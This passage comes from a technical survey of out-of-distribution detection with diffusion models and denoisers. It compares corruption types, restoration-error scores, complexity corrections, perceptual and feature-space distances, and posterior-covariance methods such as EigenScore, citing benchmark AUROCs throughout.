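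Kascenas and colleagues see a trade-off between restoration scores and networks trained to mark artificial defects. A restoration distance is small when a lesion is only slightly darker or lighter than the tissue around it, as with some strokes. A network trained to mark defects doesn't depend on that distance and may find such lesions more easily. It also lets doctors or engineers use what they know about likely faults. But it can lose the main advantage of a restoration score, which is that the builder needs no examples or description of the unfamiliar data.

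### Local and global damage

Ye and colleagues criticise Gaussian noise for being too local. A network can correct each pixel from its neighbours, so it can remove the noise without learning anything about the objects in the picture. Rotation is global, because a network cannot reliably undo it from a small part of the image. The large improvement they got from rotation fits this argument.

The other experiments suggest that a wider reach is not always better. In the mask comparison, a single large hole did worse than scattered small ones on all three pairs of small images. Kascenas and colleagues tested this more directly by varying the size of the blobs in their noise, from a separate random value for each pixel to a single value added to the entire scan. Both extremes did much worse than the 16-by-16 grid. The single value affects the whole scan, but the network only has to correct the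 overall brightness to repair it.

The same blob size worked best for MRI and CT, and the coarseness of the noise mattered more than its strength. This makes it more plausible that a builder could choose the noise without examples of the abnormalities, although both datasets contained only head scans and had been prepared in similar ways.

Medium-sized noise blobs worked best for lesions of all sizes when Kascenas and colleagues placed artificial bright spheres, 5 to 50 millimetres across, in CT scans. Wyatt and colleagues, however, present simplex noise as a way to control the size of the abnormalities that a detector finds. The CT test does not rule out such an effect in diffusion models, because it used the denoising autoencoder, which receives no noise at test time.

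Damage can also be limited to a small part of the image. *Patch2Loc* describes a diffusion model by Behrendt and colleagues that adds noise to one patch of a brain slice and restores only that patch. The rest of the slice stays intact, so the model can use it to infer what kind of brain the slice shows.

None of these studies ranks all the kinds of damage under the same conditions. Liu and colleagues' comparison of masks and noise is the strictest, because each test pair uses a single trained network. Ye, Sun, Wyatt, Kascenas and their colleagues retrained a network for each kind of damage, so their results reflect what each network learned as well as what the damage removed.

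Comparisons between studies are much weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both hid part of each image and measured perceptual distance, yet their AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN were 0.992 and 0.864. They used different networks, masks and numbers of attempts, so the gap is little evidence for the effect of any one of these. Ye and colleagues scored 0.82 with rotation after training on a single class of CIFAR-10, while Liu and colleagues scored 0.607 with a checkerboard after training on all ten classes and testing against CIFAR-100. Because the tasks differ, these scores don't show that rotation is better for telling similar images apart. Most photographs in both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the right way up, so rotation may help less in distinguishing the two sets.

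## What should the restored copy be compared with?

Most restoration scores compare the restored copy only with the original. This comparison leaves out how much the damage changed the input, which matters when a mask or blur changes some inputs more than others.

Gaussian noise of fixed strength mostly avoids the problem. It does the same average damage to every image, so improvement, restoration error and the ratio of error to damage all rank inputs in the same order. But the tester has to measure the damage correctly. A diffusion model's noisy copy is $\alpha_t x + \beta_t\varepsilon$, which has to be divided by $\alpha_t$ before it is compared with the original. Otherwise the expected damage to a pixel of value $x$ is $(1-\alpha_t)^2x^2 + \beta_t^2$, which is larger for very bright and very dark pixels than for mid-grey ones, whose value is usually 0. Clipping noisy pixels to the valid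 range also makes the damage depend on the image. So does measuring it with a perceptual distance, because the same noise can change a network's features more on one image than on another.

### Error, improvement and ratio

Blur shows how far the possible scores can disagree. Suppose we blur two four-pixel patches, one smooth and one detailed, by replacing every pixel with its patch's average. Suppose the restoration model then recovers most of the detailed pattern but leaves the smooth patch as it was after blurring.

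| | Smooth patch | Detailed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.49, 0.51, 0.49, 0.51 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 |
| Blurred | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Restored | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 |
| Damage (mean squared) | 0.0001 | 0.16 |
| Restoration error | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Improvement | 0 | 0.15 |
| Error divided by damage | 1 | 0.0625 |

The detailed patch looks far less familiar by restoration error, since its error is a hundred times larger. It looks more familiar by improvement, because the model repaired most of the damage to it and none of the damage to the smooth patch. Masks and erosion cause the same disagreement. Erosion replaces each pixel with the darkest one nearby, so it leaves a flat area unchanged.

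Improvement favours detailed inputs, whereas restoration error favours smooth ones, because improvement can't exceed the damage. Restoring the smooth patch perfectly would give an improvement of only 0.0001, while a detailed patch would get 0.08 even if half of its squared damage remained.

Dividing the error by the damage corrects for this. The ratio is 0 for the perfectly restored smooth patch and 0.5 for the half-restored detailed one. But it becomes unstable when the damage is small. If the restored smooth patch is too bright by 0.02, about five of the 255 steps between black and white, its error rises to 0.0005 and its ratio to 5. Blurring does no damage to a completely uniform patch, so its ratio is undefined.

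Adding a small constant to the damage before dividing prevents this, but the constant affects the ranking. With a constant of 0.001, the slightly too bright smooth patch scores 0.45 and the detailed patch 0.06. With 0.01, they score 0.050 and 0.059, so the order reverses. It is safer to total the errors and the damage separately over many patches or masks, then divide once. For these two patches, the combined ratio is 0.066, while the average of the separate ratios is 2.5, almost all of it from the patch that the blur barely changed.

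### Correcting for complexity

Measuring the damage is an indirect way to allow for how much detail an input contains. Another approach is to estimate the detail itself and subtract its effect. The best-known version comes from likelihood-based detection. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), by Serrà and colleagues, shows that generative models tend to give complex images lower likelihoods. The proposed correction uses the size of the image file after lossless compression, $L(x)$, measured in bits:

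$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

A photograph of a house number has a high likelihood partly because it is plain, and plain images compress to small files. Serrà and colleagues therefore use compressed file size to measure complexity, and their score is high when an image's likelihood is low for its complexity. They interpret the score as a likelihood-ratio test in which the compressor replaces a second model.

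The correction can make a large difference when the two kinds of data differ in complexity. For a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, Choi and colleagues list an AUROC against SVHN of 0.180 without the correction and 0.870 with it. Against CIFAR-100, whose images are about as complex as CIFAR-10's, the AUROC rose only from 0.520 to 0.568.

In the benchmark of Javid and colleagues, correcting for complexity slightly lowered the diffusion likelihood's AUROC, from 0.545 to 0.540 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and from 0.584 to 0.576 on average. The correction probably helps only when the likelihood has a strong complexity bias, and the two diffusion likelihoods evidently differed in how strong theirs was. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) also reports that the correction makes detection worse on pairs where plain likelihood already works.

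Complexity bias also occurs outside images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) describes a diffusion model trained on molecular complexes with whole protein families left out. Its likelihoods gave the right ranking on eight of nine datasets, but wrongly made the ninth, a set of low-complexity interactions, look familiar.

A denoiser can supply its own estimate of complexity. Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, start from the fact that faint noise is easier to recognise on a plain image than on a detailed one, even if the plain image is unfamiliar. They average the network's error in predicting the noise twice, once over weak noise levels only ($t < k$) and once over the whole range up to $T$. Their score is the difference:

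$$\mathrm{CCLR} = \mathcal{L}_{<k} - \mathcal{L}_{<T}.$$

A low value marks an input as unfamiliar, because its error over the whole noise range is higher than expected from its error at weak noise. The averages use absolute errors and give more weight to stronger noise.

With clothing as the familiar data and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar data, the average error over all noise levels had an AUROC of 0.784. Subtracting it from the weak-noise average raised the AUROC to 0.985 when $k$ was half of $T$. The choice of $k$ hardly mattered on this pair, since every smaller value tested, down to a twentieth of $T$, gave 1.000.

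Their result for CIFAR-10 against SVHN is harder to interpret. The AUROC was 0.941 without the correction and between 0.947 and 0.964 with it. Yet they report that the familiar CIFAR-10 images had the higher average error across the noise range, which would normally put the uncorrected AUROC below 0.5. The two findings seem compatible only if, for this pair, a low error was treated as the sign of an unfamiliar image. A tester with only familiar data would have had no reason to interpret the score that way.

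*READ* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) corrects restoration error itself for image complexity, using an autoencoder that receives undamaged images. It measures the complexity of the familiar training images by compressing them, discards the simplest and most complex 5 per cent, and takes the rest as the normal range. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, unfamiliar images tended to have lower errors than familiar ones if they were simpler than this range, similar errors if they were within it, and higher errors if they were more complex. The correction halves the error of every image within the range and leaves the others unchanged.

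The full detector adds this error to the image's distance from the nearest class in a classifier's feature space. The correction raised the detector's mean AUROC over nine unfamiliar datasets from 0.908 to 0.923. It can do little for near-OOD data, which mostly fall within the normal range of complexity. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the full detector scored 0.792, compared with 0.797 for an earlier detector that used class distance without restoration.

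### A second restoration model as the baseline

File size is a crude measure of how hard an image is to restore. A second restoration model, trained on a broader range of data, measures this more directly. Both models restore the same damaged copy, and the score is the first model's error minus the second model's error. Goodier and Campbell describe a similar early method in which Ren and colleagues compared likelihoods from the main model with those from a background model trained on randomly altered inputs.

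The earlier split of the error into difficulty and mismatch shows what the subtraction does. Let $D_b$ be the ideal denoiser for the broad data, alongside $D_p$ for the familiar data and $D_q$ for the unfamiliar data. The difficulty of the unfamiliar data contributes equally to both models' errors, so it cancels, and the average score on unfamiliar data is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\|D_q - D_p\|^2 - \mathbb{E}_q\|D_q - D_b\|^2.$$

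The average score on unfamiliar data is positive if the broad denoiser is closer than the familiar denoiser, $D_p$, to the best denoiser for that data. On familiar data, the average score cannot be above zero, because no denoiser has a lower average error there than $D_p$. If we add up the differences over all signal-to-noise ratios, with the weights that turn squared error into likelihood, the Gaussian baseline also cancels and the total is $2\log\,[b(x)/p(x)]$, where $b$ and $p$ are the densities of the broad and familiar data.

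The broad model has to restore the unfamiliar data well, though, and more varied training data don't guarantee that. In the inverted one-number example, the familiar denoiser's average errors were 0.5 on familiar numbers and 0.3125 on the unfamiliar ones from $N(0,0.25)$. A denoiser built for the unfamiliar numbers has errors of 0.68 and 0.2. Subtracting these from the familiar denoiser's errors gives scores of $-0.18$ for familiar numbers and $0.11$ for unfamiliar ones, so the unfamiliar numbers score higher, as they should. A denoiser built for the wider distribution $N(0,4)$ has errors of 0.68 and 0.65, which give scores of $-0.18$ and $-0.34$, so the unfamiliar numbers still score lower. The broad training data need to include inputs similar to the unfamiliar ones, which again requires guessing what those will be.

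### Restoring the restored image

Choi and colleagues obtain a baseline without a second model. Their score, *Projection Regret*, compares the error of restoring the input with the error of restoring an image the model has already restored.

The method was designed for unfamiliar images with familiar backgrounds. For example, a model trained on photographs of churches may turn a bridge into a church but leave the sky and ground nearly unchanged. Because the bridge takes up a small part of the picture, the perceptual distance between the original and the restored copy can be smaller than for a real church with a complicated background.

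Let $\Pi_t(x)$ be a sharp restoration of $x$ from noise level $t$, which Choi and colleagues call a projection. They first restore the input from noise level $s$ to get $x' = \Pi_s(x)$, and then compute

$$S_{\mathrm{PR}}(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\big[d(x, \Pi_t(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}\,\big[d(x', \Pi_t(x'))\big].$$

The restored image $x'$ has a background similar to the original's, but its content already resembles the training data. Restoring it again should change the background about as much as the first restoration did, but change the content very little. Subtracting the second restoration distance from the first should therefore remove the background's contribution and leave the change in content.

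This baseline should also be well calibrated. If the input is familiar and the sampler is ideal, $x'$ is a random draw from the familiar data. Both terms then have the same average, so the score averages zero on familiar data whatever distance the tester uses.

This does not guarantee a positive score on unfamiliar data. If familiar numbers come from $N(0,1)$, both restorations use noise of variance 1, and the distance is squared error, the score for a number $x$ is $3(x^2-1)/16$. Unfamiliar numbers from $N(0,0.25)$ then score $-0.14$ on average, which is still lower than the familiar average of zero.

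The subtraction helped considerably on photographs when LPIPS was the distance. The table shows AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The comparison detector is Liu and colleagues' mask-filling method (Lift, Map, Detect), run on the same consistency model as the other three scores. LSUN contains scenes, and ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | ImageNet |
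|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, Map, Detect | 0.979 | 0.620 | 0.734 | 0.686 |
| Perceptual error after one restoration | 0.966 | 0.667 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| The same, minus the error of the second restoration | 0.986 | 0.760 | 0.828 | 0.795 |
| Projection Regret, summed over several pairs of noise levels | 0.993 | 0.775 | 0.837 | 0.814 |

Subtracting the second error added 0.093 on CIFAR-100, which was most of the gain there. Choi and colleagues chose the single pair of noise levels in the middle rows because of its result on CIFAR-100, so those figures are somewhat favourable. For the full score, they first searched for noise levels that separated familiar images from rotated copies of them, then added up the scores for several pairs around the best setting. This search needs no unfamiliar data. They also removed classes that overlapped with the familiar ones from the unfamiliar datasets, so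 their figures are hard to compare with those from other papers.

A test with coloured digits checked the reasoning about backgrounds more directly. The unfamiliar images had the same coloured backgrounds as the familiar ones but showed different digits. Projection Regret had an AUROC of 0.990, compared with 0.867 for an earlier detector that also used class labels.

The method helped much less with models trained on CIFAR-100. Against CIFAR-10 it scored 0.577, barely above the 0.573 of Lift, Map, Detect, and against SVHN it scored lower, at 0.945 compared with 0.968. A model that has learned a hundred kinds of object may restore an unfamiliar animal or vehicle without changing its content much, in which case the subtraction would show little. Other detectors also do poorly on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. None of the thirteen in the benchmark by Javid and colleagues scored above 0.657.

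### Pixels or perceptual features

The choice of distance can matter as much as the choice of baseline. Graham and colleagues also computed their score with LPIPS alone, so LPIPS can be compared with squared error and with the two combined.

| Familiar / unfamiliar | Squared error | LPIPS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
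| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.863 | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.990 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.996 |
| Mean of all 15 pairs | 0.717 | 0.748 | 0.795 |

Squared error and LPIPS fail on different pairs of datasets. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, squared error tends to score house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images, while LPIPS separates the two almost perfectly. When the unfamiliar data are faces, LPIPS is no better than guessing and squared error does moderately well. Averaging the two distances does about as well as the better one on both pairs, and better than either on some other pairs. This is a good reason to use both when the builder doesn't know what the unfamiliar data will be.

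Comparing local structure alone does not give the benefit of LPIPS. Choi and colleagues replaced LPIPS in Projection Regret with SSIM, a formula that compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two images. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 fell from 0.993 to 0.328 against SVHN and from 0.775 to 0.629 against CIFAR-100.

However, LPIPS uses knowledge from outside the familiar data. Graham and colleagues' version compares features from AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs. For this reason, *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* says that a detector which relies on LPIPS is not fully unsupervised. This matters for the standard tests because the network's broad set of labelled training photographs probably includes many of the animals and vehicles that serve as unfamiliar data.

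Choi and colleagues tried replacing the outside network with features from the restoration model itself. They add very weak noise to the original and the restored copy, pass both through the model, and measure the angle between their internal features at each position. With this distance, Projection Regret scored 0.734 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 0.917 against SVHN, both lower than with LPIPS. It scored higher than with LPIPS on LSUN, at 0.865 compared with 0.837, and the two were practically equal on ImageNet. An outside network therefore seems helpful but not essential. However, developers can use LPIPS to train a consistency model, which would give the restoration model some outside knowledge.

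### Comparing what a classifier makes of each image

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perceptual Distance*, argue against measuring how visually similar an image is to its restored copy, because the similarity can be low for a familiar image full of unusual detail and high for an unfamiliar image made of ordinary textures. Their examples use Lift, Map, Detect with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes. The model filled the masked parts of unfamiliar photographs so convincingly that the results differed little from the originals.

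Their alternative passes the original and the restored copy through the classifier that the detector is meant to protect, and makes two comparisons:

- **Features.** They measure the distance between the two sets of features just before the classifier's output. This is a *Mahalanobis distance*, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the features of training images vary little.
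- **Confidence.** From the classifier's raw class scores $z_i$, they compute the *energy* $\log\sum_i e^{z_i}$, which is high when the classifier strongly favours some class. They then divide the original's energy by the restored copy's. A ratio below 1 means that restoration made the image look more like a known class.

Fang and colleagues show unfamiliar images that only one of the comparisons detects. Pages of text looked enough like book covers to keep the classifier confident, but the diffusion model turned them into photographic scenes, so the feature distance was large. In another case, the model turned a cockatiel into a hamster, which the energy ratio detected but the feature distance did not.

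Averaged over four unfamiliar datasets, the feature distance alone had an AUROC of 0.808, the energy ratio 0.718 and the combination 0.847. On the same data, Lift, Map, Detect scored 0.545 and the detector of Graham and colleagues 0.493. Not all of this large gap comes from the distance, because Fang and colleagues also use the classifier's predicted label to guide the restoration and remove unusual components from the restored copy's features before comparing them. Without this removal, the combination scored 0.805.

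Much of the result can also be achieved with the classifier alone. A detector that uses only the Mahalanobis distance between an image's features and those of the training classes scored 0.843, almost the same as the full method's 0.847. With a different classifier, the full method had a clearer lead, scoring 0.859 compared with 0.801 for the best detector without a diffusion model. The restored copy therefore adds information, but how much depends on the classifier.

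Moving the comparison into a classifier's features doesn't remove complexity bias either. Jiang and colleagues measured an autoencoder's error in both pixels and features. In both cases, the error was lower for simple unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, similar for medium ones and higher for complex ones. Averaged over nine unfamiliar datasets, their feature-space restoration error had an AUROC of 0.754 by itself, compared with 0.902 for the distance to the nearest class. Adding the two scores gave an AUROC of 0.908.

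### Restoring features instead of images

The detectors so far restore an image and then choose how to compare it. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that most diffusion detectors add their noise to the image, although they could add it to a network's internal features instead. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do this as follows:

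1. Pass the image through an encoder already trained on ImageNet.
2. Take the features from five stages of the encoder, from early ones that respond to edges and textures to later ones that respond to objects. Average each feature over the whole image, rescale the results for each stage, and join them into a list of 720 numbers.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the list.
4. Restore it with a small diffusion model trained on the features of familiar images.
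5. Compare the original and restored features.

The diffusion model doesn't reproduce individual pixels, so the method is fast. It processed 999 images per second, compared with 11 for the pixel-based detector of Graham and colleagues. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its mean AUROC across seven unfamiliar datasets was 0.988 using squared error, compared with 0.782 for the pixel-based detector. It worked best with weak noise, around steps 3 to 10 out of 100. Features from all five stages generally worked better than those from the last stage alone.

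The choice of distance still matters when features are compared. Yang and colleagues tested three scores with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and six unfamiliar datasets. Squared error averaged 0.864. The second score was this error subtracted from the error the diffusion model made after its first round of training. It measures how much further training helped on each input, and it averaged 0.892. The third score did best, at 0.972. It used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It also gave each stage of the encoder equal weight, whereas squared error gives more weight to stages with more features. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, cosine similarity again did best, at 0.997, but the second score averaged slightly less than squared error, 0.985 compared with 0.988.

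The result depends on how well the features are restored as well as on the encoder's outside knowledge. When Yang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with an autoencoder and kept the same kind of features, the mean AUROC for CIFAR-10 fell from 0.997 to 0.812, and against SVHN it was only 0.577. The encoder still limits the detector, because no restoration can distinguish two images that have the same features. Yang and colleagues also say that performance depends on the encoder's quality. Their main comparisons leave out CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, so the high averages don't show how well feature restoration handles the near-OOD pair on which pixel-based scores are weakest.

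## Why are some unfamiliar inputs restored better than familiar ones?

Javid and colleagues found that the one-step squared error was usually lower for house numbers than for the photographs a model was trained on. The AUROC was 0.148 with a model trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.122 with one trained on CIFAR-100. With a model trained on house numbers, photographs from either set had higher errors than house numbers in more than 99 per cent of comparisons.

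At least three things contribute to inversions. Unfamiliar inputs can be simpler than familiar ones, or they can lie between groups of familiar inputs. A trained network can also learn regularities that hold for most images, regardless of what the images show.

### Simpler data

Simple inputs have an advantage under many kinds of restoration when error is measured pixel by pixel. When Liu and colleagues scored their mask-filling restorations by squared error instead of perceptual distance, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 0.992 to 0.155. Plain autoencoders also fail on this pair, as noted earlier, so the problem isn't specific to noise or diffusion models.

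Liu and colleagues found the same asymmetry for written characters. After training on Japanese characters, a plain autoencoder restored handwritten digits better than new Japanese characters, so its AUROC for detecting the digits was 0.102. After training on digits, its AUROC for detecting Japanese characters was 0.999. Mask filling with squared error scored 0.835 in the first case, so damaging the input can prevent this inversion on some data.

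Javid and colleagues estimated both terms of the error gap, the difference in difficulty and the mismatch, to find out how much of the SVHN inversion comes from simplicity. For difficulty, they compared the error of a denoiser trained and tested on house numbers with the error of the CIFAR denoiser on CIFAR photographs. For the mismatch, they gave both denoisers the same noisy house numbers and measured the squared difference between their outputs.

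House numbers were much easier to restore, and the mismatch offset only 18 to 51 per cent of that advantage, depending on the noise level and the model, so they were still restored better. The two estimated terms added up to within 1.3 per cent of the observed gap at weak noise and within 8.3 per cent overall, which is consistent with the theory.

### Data between familiar groups

Unfamiliar data can also get low errors because of where they lie relative to the familiar data. Suppose the familiar data lie on two parallel sheets and the unfamiliar data lie on a third sheet halfway between them. Position along the sheets has the same distribution for both, so it contributes equally to their average errors, and any difference between those averages comes from position across the gap.

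Put the familiar sheets at $-m$ and $+m$ and the unfamiliar one at 0. Let $\sigma = \beta_t/\alpha_t$ be the strength of the noise relative to the data, and let $y$ be the noisy position on the scale of the original data. The ideal denoiser for the familiar data returns

$$D(y) = m\tanh\left(\frac{m\,y}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The function $\tanh$ rises smoothly from $-1$ to $1$, passing through 0. If the noisy position is clearly on one side, the denoiser returns a position close to the familiar sheet on that side. If the noisy position could have come from either sheet, the denoiser averages the two and returns a position near 0, where the unfamiliar data are.

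With $m = 1$, this is the earlier example with familiar numbers $-1$ and $+1$. The table gives the ideal denoiser's average squared errors. The last two columns give the *remaining variance*, which measures how uncertain the original remains under the familiar distribution once the noisy copy is known.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Error, familiar (±1) | Error, unfamiliar (0) | Remaining variance, familiar | Remaining variance, unfamiliar |
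|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The errors are in the right order at $\sigma = 0.5$ but reversed at 1 and 2. The bound mentioned earlier guarantees this reversal only above about 1.55, but here it already occurs at 1.

The proof by Javid and colleagues that every such pair of sheets has a reversal is short. Given a noisy copy, the familiar original is at either $-m$ or $+m$, so its square is always $m^2$ and its remaining variance is $v = m^2 - D(y)^2$. An unfamiliar input is at 0, so its squared error is $D(y)^2 = m^2 - v$. For familiar inputs, the average error equals the average remaining variance. If $\bar v_p$ and $\bar v_q$ are the average remaining variances for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the gap in error is

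$$\Delta = m^2 - \bar v_q - \bar v_p.$$

Under very strong noise, both variances approach $m^2$, so the gap approaches $-m^2$ and familiar inputs score higher than unfamiliar ones. The score ranks them correctly under very weak noise, because both variances approach 0 and the gap approaches $+m^2$.

A similar limit applies to a much wider range of data. When corruption removes almost all of the input, the ideal denoiser returns the average familiar input, whatever it receives. The restoration error is then the original input's squared distance from that average. Unfamiliar data therefore get lower errors than familiar data whenever they lie closer to the average, whether because they vary less or because they lie near the middle of the familiar data.

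Javid and colleagues also computed ideal scores for familiar data made of two or four clusters in 16 dimensions, with the unfamiliar data at their centre. At a fixed noise level, moving four clusters farther apart corrected the inverted score, so that unfamiliar data scored higher than familiar data. Letting each cluster spread out in more directions lowered the AUROC of restoration error from about 0.61 to 0.30. With two clusters, the score was inverted only at a higher noise level.

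We can't tell from a negative difficulty term whether data are simpler or lie between groups. In the example with $\sigma = 2$, the unfamiliar input is always 0, so its own ideal denoiser makes no error. The difference in difficulty is $-0.80$ and the mismatch is 0.17, a split similar to the one for house numbers. But an inversion caused by position between groups disappears when the noise is too weak to hide which group an input belongs to. The inversion for house numbers persisted at every noise level measured, including weak ones, which suggests that simplicity matters more there.

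### Networks that generalise

Simplicity can't fully explain why house numbers are restored well. Under weak noise, an ideal denoiser would turn a house number into something close to the nearest CIFAR-10 photograph, producing a very large mismatch. A real network behaves differently, so the measured mismatch is small.

Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, trained two denoisers on separate sets of images from the same source. With enough training images, the two networks learned almost the same function, so neither was merely reproducing its own training set. The networks removed noise by shrinking wave-like patterns that followed the contours and smooth regions of each image. They did this even after training on artificial images for which different patterns would have worked better. A denoiser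 that works this way can probably remove noise from the outline of a digit about as well as from the outline of a truck.

*An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) explains generalisation through two restrictions on convolutional networks: each output pixel depends mainly on the surrounding input patch, and the network treats patches the same way wherever they are. The best denoiser under these restrictions can combine patches from different training images into new pictures, and its outputs closely matched those of trained convolutional networks. House numbers consist largely of flat areas and simple edges, which are also common in CIFAR-10 photographs. Javid and colleagues cite both works to explain why a denoiser can restore unfamiliar inputs well.

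Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) give more evidence in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*. They used a diffusion model trained only on faces to turn CIFAR-10 and SVHN images into noise along the model's deterministic path. If a model's noise predictions are badly wrong for an image, this path should not end in ordinary Gaussian noise. Most of the images did become approximately Gaussian noise, although some kept visible traces of the original. A model trained on ImageNet behaved similarly.

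Simplicity and generalisation therefore both contribute to the SVHN inversion. House numbers are easy to restore, and the denoiser generalises well enough that training it on other images adds too little error to outweigh this advantage. A better network may not help, since better generalisation can also lower errors on unfamiliar images.

### How the denoiser responds to a small change

The table for the two sheets suggests using the remaining variance as the score instead. It is higher for the unfamiliar input at all three noise levels, including those where that input has the lower restoration error. At $\sigma = 2$ the denoiser restores 0 well because it averages two very different possibilities, but the variance is still high because those possibilities are far apart.

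A tester can measure this variance without knowing the familiar distribution, by changing the noisy copy slightly and observing how much the output changes. In one dimension, *Miyasawa's identity* states that

$$\mathrm{Var}_p(x \mid x_t) = \frac{\beta_t^2}{\alpha_t}\,\frac{\partial D_p(x_t,t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

Raising $x_t$ by a small amount $\delta$ multiplies the weight of each clean number $x$ that could have produced the noisy copy by $e^{\alpha_t x\,\delta/\beta_t^2}$, apart from a common factor. Larger numbers gain weight, so the weighted average, which is the denoiser's output, rises. It moves a lot if the plausible clean numbers are far apart and not at all if only one is plausible. In the two-sheet example with $\sigma = 1$, the slope of the denoiser is 1 at a noisy position of 0, 0.42 at 1 and 0.07 at 2.

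For an image, the slope becomes a matrix called the *Jacobian*, which describes how each output pixel changes with each input pixel. The variance becomes the *posterior covariance*, a matrix describing how the plausible originals differ from one another. Its largest eigenvalue is the variance along the direction where they differ most.

In the two-sheet model, the total remaining variance is higher on average for unfamiliar inputs at every noise level between clean data and pure noise, because their noisy copies land more often near the middle, where the denoiser's output is most sensitive. Javid and colleagues prove the same for the sum of the few largest eigenvalues, provided that uncertainty along the sheets doesn't crowd out uncertainty about which sheet the input came from. When the noise is strong, as at $\sigma = 2$, the difference is small, and a tester would need many noise draws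 to detect it.

The guarantee doesn't cover data that are only simpler. In the earlier example with familiar numbers from $N(0,1)$ and noise of variance 1, the remaining variance is 0.5 for every input. So this variance can't detect the narrower distribution that gave an inversion earlier, or even the shifted distribution $N(3,1)$, for which restoration error had an AUROC of 0.97.

The remaining variance can also be low for an unfamiliar input. If the familiar numbers are $-1$ and $+1$ and a tester adds noise of variance 1 to the number 5, the denoiser almost always returns a value close to $+1$. The remaining variance is nearly zero, so the input looks very familiar by that score, but the squared error is about 16. This is a good reason to combine the two scores instead of replacing one with the other.

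### EigenScore

Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, turn posterior covariance into a detector. Computing the whole Jacobian of an image would be expensive, so they estimate only its most important directions:

1. Add noise to the image and choose a few random directions in pixel space.
2. For each direction, shift the noisy image slightly forwards and backwards, denoise both versions, and take the difference between the outputs.
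3. Make the resulting directions perpendicular to one another and repeat. After a few rounds they approach the directions to which the denoiser responds most strongly.
4. Add up the three largest eigenvalues and combine the results over 20 noise draws.
5. Convert the result at each noise level to a Z-score using familiar images, and add the Z-scores.

With five fixed noise levels, the mean AUROC over the twelve pairs of image sets was 0.834, compared with 0.652 for squared error at the same levels. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where most restoration scores are close to 0.6, the AUROC was 0.869. Using the largest eigenvalue alone gave a mean of 0.840, about the same as using the sum of three.

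The paper's main reported mean is higher, at 0.869, but Shoushtari and colleagues chose the noise levels and averaging method separately for each pair of datasets, using a validation set that included 500 unfamiliar images. This tuning mattered most for CIFAR-100 against CelebA, where the detector scored 0.700 using only strong noise and 0.448 with the fixed levels. A tester without examples of the unfamiliar data would probably get results closer to those with fixed levels.

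The theoretical argument for the method has a gap. Shoushtari and colleagues show that a denoiser built for one kind of data does better on that data than a denoiser built for another kind. They conclude that a denoiser has a higher average error on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. But their proof compares two denoisers on the same data, while a detector compares one denoiser's errors on two kinds of data. A later paper by Javid and colleagues shows that a denoiser's error can be either higher or lower on unfamiliar data than on familiar data.

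Shoushtari and colleagues also treat the average error and the average remaining variance as equal, but they are equal only for familiar data. In the two-sheet example with $\sigma = 2$, the unfamiliar input has an error of 0.17 and a remaining variance of 0.83. This difference helps the method, because eigenvalues would be no better than restoration error if the two were always equal.

Both papers warn against strong noise. Shoushtari and colleagues argue that all eigenvalues approach the variance of the noise as it grows. Javid and colleagues prove a different limit, the ordinary covariance of the familiar data. This agrees with the one-number example, where the remaining variance for $N(0,1)$ approaches 1 as the noise grows. Neither limit depends on the input. Going from five noise levels to ten lowered EigenScore's mean AUROC from 0.834 to 0.808.

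### Sensitivity inside the network

Javid and colleagues' detector, DUO, combines restoration error with a measure of sensitivity taken inside the network. In a toy example of what sensitivity can add, familiar numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, unfamiliar ones are spread evenly between 2 and 2.5, and an internal feature equals $x$ for the familiar numbers and $2(x-2)$ for the unfamiliar ones. The feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both groups, so its value can't distinguish them. But a small change in the input changes the feature twice as much for unfamiliar numbers, so sensitivity separates the two groups perfectly.

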